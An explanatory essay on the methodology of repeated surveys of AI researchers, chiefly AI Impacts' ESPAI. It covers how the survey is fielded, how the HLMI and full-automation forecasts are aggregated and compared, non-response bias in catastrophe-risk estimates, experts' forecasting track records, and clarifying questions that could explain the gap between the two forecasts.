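# Designing repeated surveys of AI experts: what to ask, which beliefs to compare and how often to ask again

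## How AI researchers have been surveyed since 2016

In surveys of AI experts, researchers estimate when machines will reach certain levels of ability and how good or bad the consequences will be. Nobody has a well-tested model for predicting either, so journalists and policymakers quote the researchers' guesses. They most often quote the year by which machines are expected to match people at everything and the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

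*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists surveys of this kind going back to 2009, mostly by different teams. One series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has repeated nearly the same questions for long enough to show a trend. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts finds people to survey through publication lists, mostly from conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues: ICLR, a third machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It invites everyone with a recent paper at one of these venues whose email address it can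 find. This method avoids having to judge who counts as an expert, but it leaves out people who build AI systems and don't publish.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace published in October 2025, describes how the team recruited respondents in 2023. The team wrote individually to around 20,000 researchers. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to reply or refuse because of them. The team sent a pre-announcement before the invitation and many reminders after it, and paid some 2,000 respondents about $50 each for roughly 15 minutes. These steps were meant to bring in people with no particular interest in the subject, so that the results would not reflect only the views of enthusiasts.

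AI Impacts has far more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so software randomly selects which ones each respondent sees. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023 the questionnaire covered 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment processing site from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a hit artist. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, which produced around 250 estimates per task. These numbers are small because of the random selection, though readers sometimes attribute them to people refusing to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

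Respondents are also randomly assigned one of two formats for the timing questions. Half get fixed years and state the probability that a milestone will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half get fixed probabilities and state the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person keeps the same format throughout to limit confusion.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

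ESPAI has two questions about machines overtaking people at everything. One is about tasks, the other about occupations.

The task version concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents read that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without a major disruption.

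The occupation version is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do it without human help, better and at lower cost than people, with the same exception for jury members and the same emphasis on feasibility. Before answering, respondents estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too.

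In every round, respondents have put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the definitions of the two events look almost the same.

Both questions produce three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues turn these into one date in two steps. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a flexible curve for waiting times, which starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. It gives a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that respondent *i* assigns to the milestone having become feasible by time *t*. They then average the curves over all *n* respondents:

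F̄(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The published "50% year" is the year in which F̄(t) reaches one half.

The averaged curve can give a date that no respondent holds. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average reaches 50% in 2040, though neither researcher puts the chance by then at 50%. The averaged date can also differ from the median of the individual answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, or 2116. The averaged curve for the same round gives 2136. Part of that gap may come from the question format, since only the fixed-probabilities group would give an answer like "100 years". Anyone comparing an ESPAI date with one from another survey should first check that both teams combined their answers in the same way.

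### The four rounds

| Fielded | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

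The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. Some accounts give 2059 rather than 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The difference seems to be due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues also put that forecast at 37 years, or 2059 if counted from 2022. The table keeps 2060, the figure they use when they compare rounds.

AI Impacts released the results of the latest round in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures in the bottom row, apart from the number of respondents, come from an account by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. The team then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. The 10% response rate counts all 2,052 replies. AI Impacts describes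 this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

The HLMI column is the one people quote. Its date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the second and third rounds, which were roughly fifteen months apart and between which ChatGPT was launched, and another five years earlier by the fourth. Respondents in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away, while those in 2024 put it 18 years away.

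The date in the FAOL column moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date did not change. The FAOL date then moved earlier, first by 48 years and then by 18. Researchers therefore seem to have grown more cautious between 2016 and 2022 if one looks at the FAOL question, but not if one looks at the similar HLMI question.

Of the 18 specific tasks that respondents had forecast dates for in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks common to both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some of this difference is to be expected, because respondents thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away, and a near date has less room to move than a distant one. Still, a report based only on the task answers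 would have described a modest shift in opinion in 2023, rather than the dramatic one in the HLMI answers.

Averages also don't show how much respondents disagree. Individual forecasts for HLMI ranged very widely in both 2022 and 2023. The confidence band around the average was narrower in 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing agreement. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, however widely individual views vary.

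### Fresh samples, standing groups and random versions

ESPAI is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that in each round the organizers draw a new sample from the same kind of population, in this case researchers who have recently published at leading venues. The same person may be sampled more than once, but the design doesn't depend on this. Drawing a new sample keeps the survey current as the field grows, because the next round can include people who have entered since the last one.

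Surveying a separate sample each round can't show who changed their mind. If half of all researchers expect HLMI by 2040 and half by 2080 in one round, and the next round finds the same split, everyone may have kept their view, or the two groups may have swapped views. Separate samples would give the same results in both cases. A *panel* can distinguish them because the organizers survey the same people each time and can compare each person's old and new answers.

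The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members are experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. They all receive a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month. The institute plans to continue for three years, which would make about 36 waves, compared with ESPAI's four rounds in eight years.

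Asking several groups the same questions also allows comparisons that are impossible with ESPAI. Portfolio reports that LEAP's members of the public expected less progress than its experts on 71% of the forecasts. The experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

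Panel members drop out, and those who stay may answer differently because they have answered so often. A panel also misses new entrants to the field unless the organizers recruit them. A fresh sample is therefore better for finding out what AI researchers think in a given year, but only a panel can show whether the same people changed their minds, and by how much.

Either design can include a *split ballot*, in which the organizers randomly divide the respondents of one round into groups and give each group a different version of a question, or different questions altogether. ESPAI's two formats for timing questions are a split ballot. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, and the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34. Because respondents were assigned at random, a difference that large has to come from the format rather than from differences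 between the researchers in each group. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have published one of those numbers without knowing that the other format produced a different one.

AI Impacts also gives different respondents different wordings of its question about human extinction. In 2023, about a quarter saw a version limited to the next hundred years, and the rest saw one of two other wordings. The median answer for each wording was either 5% or 10%.

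Each extra version leaves fewer respondents per wording, which makes each estimate noisier. A bigger problem is that nobody answers both versions, so the survey can show that two groups disagree, but not whether a particular person would have given conflicting answers, or would have noticed the conflict and resolved it. Randomly assigning topics creates the same problem on a larger scale. If one person predicts when truck driving will be automated and another rates the danger of misinformation, no analysis can recover how the two beliefs are related within one person.

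### What Mowshowitz asked for

In January 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the results of the 2023 round question by question in *AI Impacts Survey*. He asked whoever ran the next survey for more clarifying questions, correlations between what respondents expect and what they worry about, descriptions of the futures they have in mind, and a new round within about six months.

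His comments on HLMI make the clearest case for clarifying questions. He called the definition "a very high bar" and pointed out that it covers every task, including physical ones, though a reader might assume it means intellectual work. ESPAI's own list of tasks includes installing the wiring in a house. A respondent who pictures electricians and one who pictures office work can share every belief about AI and still give dates decades apart. The published date doesn't show which interpretation is typical, but a follow-up question could.

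His second request concerns how researchers' beliefs relate to each other, such as whether those who expect HLMI soon are the same ones who fear it. ESPAI mostly reports beliefs one at a time, and its headline results give a distribution of dates and a separate distribution of probabilities for disaster. They do include one comparison within respondents. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The field therefore doesn't split neatly into the hopeful and the frightened, but this comparison is between two parts of a single question about outcomes, so it doesn't show how worry relates to timing.

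Survey respondents divide 100% among five possible outcomes for the future, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In 2016 the median answers, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately. The survey gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, but respondents have to imagine for themselves what an extremely good one would consist of, who would be in charge, and whether people would still have jobs, so two people who both give "extremely good" 20% may each be hoping for a world the other would hate.

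The last request was for a new round six months after January 2024, which meant by that summer. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and in October 2025 was still saying the results would come soon. They came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey was run.

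## What a survey answer is evidence of

In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. People cite that number as a fact about AI researchers and as a fact about AI, but it is much better evidence about the researchers.

An answer is *informative* to the extent that rival hypotheses predict different answers. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

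likelihood ratio = P(answer, if hypothesis A is true) / P(answer, if hypothesis B is true)

The odds of A against B after hearing an answer equal the odds before hearing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader is choosing between two hypotheses about AI researchers. On the "few" hypothesis, 5% of them give catastrophe at least a 5% chance. On the "half" hypothesis, 50% do. The reader thinks "few" is four times as likely as "half", then asks one randomly chosen researcher, who answers 8%. An answer of at least 5% is ten times as likely under "half" as under "few", so the odds for "half" rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. If a second random researcher also answers at least 5%, the odds rise to 100:4, or about 96%. If the reader had instead asked whether anyone could ever misuse AI, nearly every researcher would have said yes under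 either hypothesis, so even a thousand answers would hardly help the reader choose between them.

The same answer is probably weak evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 0.5%. In either case, researchers in October 2023 would have read the same papers, used the same chatbots and followed the same public argument, so they would probably have given similar answers. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, however many researchers reply. Their answers are evidence about the risk only if they have some way of detecting it, so that they would answer differently if the risk were higher.

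Readers can draw two separate inferences from a survey, one from the answers to what researchers in general believe, and one from those beliefs to what will happen. The first is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but concluding that the risk is 5% requires both.

### From the answers to what researchers believe

The reader in the example could pick researchers at random and always got a reply. In 2023, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part in its survey. If people who reply hold different views from people who don't, the results have *non-response bias*.

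We can calculate how far non-response could distort a survey result in the worst case. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 2,700 people answered that question, so roughly 1,560 of the researchers invited at 18,459 working addresses gave such an answer. If every non-respondent would have answered below 5%, the share among everyone invited would be 8%. If every non-respondent would have answered 5% or more, it would be 94%. Even 8% is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but the range is too wide for us to infer what the median researcher thinks.

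Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how strongly opinion affects replying. Call researchers worried if they would answer 5% or more, and suppose they are *s* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then

true odds that a researcher is worried = observed odds / s

The observed odds are 0.578/0.422, or about 1.37. With *s* = 3, the true share of worried researchers is 31%. With *s* = 1.4, it is just under 50%, which puts the median below 5%. So a large minority of researchers would still be worried even if selection were quite strong, but the median would be exactly 5% only if there were very little selection.

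Worry about AI risk can only make researchers more likely to answer the survey if they know that it covers risk. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, but people could open the questionnaire and leave after seeing the first pages. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that the invitation linked to earlier rounds and named the team's affiliations, so a curious recipient could have found out more. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of affiliations and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

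About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction irritated them. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the question. The 2022 survey was weaker in this respect, since only 73% finished it.

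We can't learn anything from a high completion rate about people who never opened the email, so Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

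These gaps matter only if the underrepresented groups hold different views. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, and seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10% on extinction, so having too few of them lowers the overall result. The comparison uses only publicly available facts about researchers, though, and industry researchers who ignored the email may hold different opinions from those who replied.

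AI Impacts puts most weight on a different check. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% said "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to raise the alarm about it. Among those who had thought about it "a lot" or more, the median was 9%. The paper's tables seem to conflict on this second group, since one shows 71% of them giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance and another shows their median as 5%, so it is safer to rely on the group who had thought little.

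This makes it very unlikely that activists produced the 5% median. It is weaker evidence against the opposite possibility, that people who find the subject silly refuse to take part. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom met such refusals in their survey of 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, told them that he would not respond to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, the opposite of what one would expect if sceptics were staying away. But the 25 who still didn't answer may have been the real sceptics. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two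 of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader posting as lilly argued that nobody can rule out serious bias with a 15% response rate on such a loaded subject. Lilly noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. AI Impacts replied that it had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for mailing lists of more than 20,000.

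Another commenter estimated the size of the bias. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 20%. The commenter thought a threefold effect implausible, because the largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5. If opinion had an effect of that size, the true figure would be between 30% and 50%. That seems a reasonable guess, and it would still mean that many researchers are worried. The guess is less reassuring about the median, because a factor of 1.4 is enough to move it.

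Lilly is right that a low response rate leaves room for bias, but a rate of 60% would also leave a lot. If 60% of those invited had responded, with answers in the same proportions, the true share of worried researchers could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The median could still be on either side of 5%.

A separate team's survey of a similar population helps more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. About 20% took part, and the team's own checks found no worrying sign of response bias. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on the same two conferences and had medians of 5%. The median researcher's answer is therefore probably a few percent, though the exact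 figure is uncertain.

Some other surveys have much stronger selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a version of ESPAI's extinction question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% in ESPAI. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, ESPAI's respondents don't look much like people who came to an event because the subject interested them.

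### From those beliefs to what will happen

Even a perfect measurement of what researchers believe would not show whether they are right. Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI in 2047, so evidence on experts' accuracy comes from questions about the near future.

The most thorough test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. They answered 172 questions and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in a September 2025 report, announced as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

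In an accompanying article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

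| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, a likelihood ratio that favors the experts' picture of AI. One can't simply multiply the four ratios, because a single development, the rapid improvement of language models, probably caused most of these results.

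The experts did less well on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology.

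Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but no such evidence for trend extension.

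That gain from pooling is a reason to run large surveys, but averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. When most respondents underestimate progress, the average does too, and inviting another thousand researchers won't correct it.

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has already made a similar miss. In a wave run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the wave closed. The 2026 question therefore can't resolve below 33%, and AI reached the score predicted for the end of 2030 several years early.

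The miss is smaller than the percentages make it look. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article noted, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. The panel also disagreed a good deal, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

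Other forecasts from around the same time as the tournament also underestimated AI progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), superforecasters in a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, ESPAI's respondents thought a system that could write a good high school history essay was years away.

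A tally of early results will overstate how often experts are too cautious, because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if the event comes early. The Olympiad question resolved in 2025 because AI systems had succeeded. If they had kept failing, forecasts of 2035 would still be unresolved. The same is true of LiveCodeBench, because the best score so far can rise but not fall. ESPAI's task forecasts are lopsided for another reason. They concern what a well-resourced lab *could* build within a year if it chose to, so a working system can prove a forecast too late, but the absence of one does little to prove a forecast too early. Benchmark scores on a fixed date don't have this problem, and the tournament's participants underestimated those as well, so experts do seem to be too cautious about benchmarks over a few years.

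The implications for longer forecasts are less clear. Moving researchers' HLMI date earlier to allow for their past caution would assume that errors about test scores carry over to every human task, including physical ones, and no resolved question tests this. There is even less evidence for judging forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Grace and colleagues note that in that tournament the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. We can't use track records on the resolved questions to decide which group to believe.

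The lack of correlation doesn't show that good short-range forecasters are bad at long-range forecasting, since the long-range outcomes aren't known yet. With only 38 questions, the measure of each person's skill is also noisy, which would hide a modest relationship. A deeper problem is that many of the short-range questions were about rare events that didn't occur. Someone who always predicts that no disaster will happen will score well in most three-year periods, whether or not the world is becoming more dangerous.

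### Whether experts have any basis for these forecasts

Some critics go further and argue that AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. On this view, a researcher who answers 5% is only reporting a mood. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that their respondents know about AI research, not forecasting, and disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth on many questions.

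Grace gives two answers in AI Impacts' FAQ. The first is that people have often taken comfort in assuming that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey shows that this assumption is false, which is a reason to investigate the danger seriously. This reply assumes only that researchers' answers reflect their beliefs, so it holds even if the critics are completely right about forecasting. If researchers have no basis for estimating the risk, as the critics argue, they also have no basis for assuring the public that it is negligible.

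Grace's second answer is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that, without trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She adds that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that a dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

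This shows that someone has to guess, but the case for asking researchers depends on the alternatives. Judging by the tournament, extending the current trend is a serious alternative for predicting a benchmark score two years away. For extinction, there is no series of past outcomes to extend, so there are fewer alternatives to researchers' guesses, but there is also no track record to show that those guesses are accurate.

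In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build policy around a single estimate. A planner who follows that advice would treat medians of 2% and 5% much the same, because either is high enough to justify having a plan.

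## Finding out what respondents took a question to mean

Mowshowitz asked for clarifying questions because he could not make sense of the 2023 round's dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) together. He suggested that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job, but he could not check this because nobody had asked the respondents what they had in mind.

A *clarifying question* is a follow-up that shows how a respondent interpreted a question, or what assumption their answer depends on. One example is "When you gave that date, were you picturing machines that could do every job, or machines that were actually doing them?" Because the respondents have just answered the original question, the survey team can count how many hold each interpretation and compare the dates they gave.

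Survey designers can try to prevent misreading by adding words to a question to tighten its definition. ESPAI's definitions already include "Think feasibility, not adoption", but adding an instruction doesn't show whether people followed it. A split ballot can show how much a change of wording moves the average answer, but not what respondents took either version to mean. It also tests only the differences that the designers thought of.

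Designers can find interpretations they hadn't thought of by having people think aloud. Before a round, AI Impacts asks test respondents to take the survey while talking about what they think the questions mean and how they arrive at their answers. An interpretation that 20% of researchers share has an 89% chance of turning up at least once in ten such interviews. But the interviews give a poor estimate of how common an interpretation is. If one turns up twice in ten interviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Grace and colleagues describe such interviews for the questions they added in 2023, but the HLMI and FAOL questions date from 2016.

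These methods work best in sequence. Interviews reveal the possible interpretations, a clarifying question shows how many respondents hold each one, and a split ballot tests whether ruling one out changes the dates respondents give. Offering "I don't understand" as an answer is no substitute, because people who confidently misread a question have no reason to choose it. ESPAI offered that option for its 11 worrying scenarios in 2023, and at most 22 of roughly 1,345 people chose it for any one scenario.

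### Why full automation comes so much later than HLMI

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) refers to machines being able to do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) to their being able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is naturally understood as a complex task or a collection of tasks, so HLMI should either include FAOL or come shortly before it. They call the gap between respondents' forecasts for the two surprising and say they don't know what causes it.

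| Round | HLMI, 10% year | FAOL, 10% year | Gap at 10% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 69 years |

In the 2024 round, the averaged forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% probability 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gaps at 10% are much smaller, so respondents are not just adding half a century to the HLMI date. The averaged FAOL curve starts a little later than the HLMI curve and then climbs far more slowly.

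The gap is also between different groups of people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Probably few or none of them answered both, because the two numbers add up to less than the 2,778 who took part and the software sends people to one question or another at each stage. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar opinions, so the results show that the questions differ in some way that matters, though not that any individual researcher holds contradictory views.

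Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. A researcher who fears a world war or a ban on AI research has to ignore that risk when giving an HLMI date, but can account for it when giving a FAOL date. To test whether this explains the gap between the two dates, a survey team could add the same assumption to the FAOL question for a random half of its respondents. If it does, that half should give FAOL dates close to the HLMI dates, while the other half's should remain decades later.

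It probably explains little. The 2023 HLMI curve passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was at roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve reached 10%. Suppose the two events are otherwise the same, and *d* is the chance of a disruption serious enough to have prevented FAOL by then:

0.10 = (1 − d) × 0.30, so d ≈ 0.67

Few researchers can have thought such a disruption had a two-in-three chance of happening within 14 years. The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that the whole gap comes from people who think some job will never be automatable. They would have to make up about two-thirds of respondents, and then the averaged curve could never reach 50%.

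Respondents asked about FAOL, unlike those asked about HLMI, first estimate when machines will take over one of the last jobs they expect to be automated. They have therefore already thought about the hardest case they could come up with, and FAOL can't sensibly arrive before that job is automated.

A team could ask a random half of the FAOL group for the FAOL date before asking about any single occupations. It could also ask half of the HLMI group to name the last task that machines will master, and then to give a date. If the order matters, asking about FAOL first should produce earlier FAOL dates, and naming the last task first should produce later HLMI dates.

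Existing data weakly suggest that respondents base their FAOL date on the last occupation to be automated. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 rounds among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, after trimming extreme answers. The date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the FAOL date about 38 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved about 12 years earlier. But the 95% interval for the last occupation's shift runs from 5 to 59 years, which is too wide to settle the question.

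An order effect would not mean that the HLMI date is better. If FAOL respondents give later dates because they have considered the hardest job, theirs may be the more careful answer, and HLMI respondents may have forgotten how much "every task" includes. Mowshowitz, however, recommends taking the HLMI date, 2047, as what researchers really think, and using the FAOL date, 2116, only for comparison with other answers to similar wording.

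**What "occupation" brings to mind.** People may think of an occupation as a position that somebody holds, with a license, an employer and customers who might prefer a human. Someone with that picture could give the date when machines will have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. This is close to Mowshowitz's guess, and a pair of questions would test it:

- "By what year could machines be built that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people?"
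- "By what year do you expect machines to be doing nearly all paid work?"

If respondents have been giving an adoption date, their answers to the first question should be close to the HLMI dates, and their answers to the second should be close to the old FAOL dates. A simpler test would be to follow the existing FAOL question with "Did your date allow for laws, licensing rules or customers who want a human?" If law and custom explain the late FAOL dates, people who answer yes should have given much later dates than people who answer no. If both groups gave equally late dates, law and custom are not the reason.

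The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are some evidence against this explanation. In 2023 respondents most often named jobs like their own, in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). If they had been thinking mainly of law and custom, many would probably have named judges and clergy, but neither legal nor religious work is in the top five. Healthcare and the arts are less clear evidence, since patients and audiences may well want a human.

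In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers both come later than HLMI. The result for AI researchers is harder to explain by licensing rules, because none reserves that job for people.

Respondents may never have considered how the two events are related. To find out, a team would have to ask the same people both questions, in random order, and then show them their answers with a follow-up question that includes "none" as an option: "You expect machines to be able to do every task by [year] and every occupation by [year]. Which occupation could they still not do in the years between?" People who had a distinction in mind should be able to name an occupation and keep both dates. People who hadn't noticed the connection should mostly choose "none" and change one of the dates.

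Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that many respondents hadn't noticed. The median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI. That implies FAOL is more likely than not within 30 years of HLMI, which is less than half the 69-year gap. The comparison is rough, because "vastly better" doesn't mention cost, and the 60% is a median while the 69-year gap comes from averaged curves. Still, the gap seems to shrink when one question mentions both events.

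The median estimate was only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Mowshowitz argues that this makes no sense because a machine able to beat people at everything would already be far ahead of them. Respondents may be distinguishing "better" from "vastly better", or they may not be picturing HLMI as the survey defined it.

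Inattention looks like the best supported of these explanations, but several could be partly right. A team could test the differences in wording and order in one experiment by independently randomizing the disruption sentence, the order of the questions and the choice between "task" and "occupation". Each comparison would then use the whole sample, but the results would still be imprecise. The comparison of FAOL dates between 2022 and 2023 had a margin of error of about 24 years either way, with only about 100 people in the smaller group. Splitting 774 people into two equal groups would reduce the margin to roughly 16 years. An experiment of that size could detect a cause that explains half the gap, but would probably miss one that explains only ten years of it.

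### Seventeen years or thirty-four

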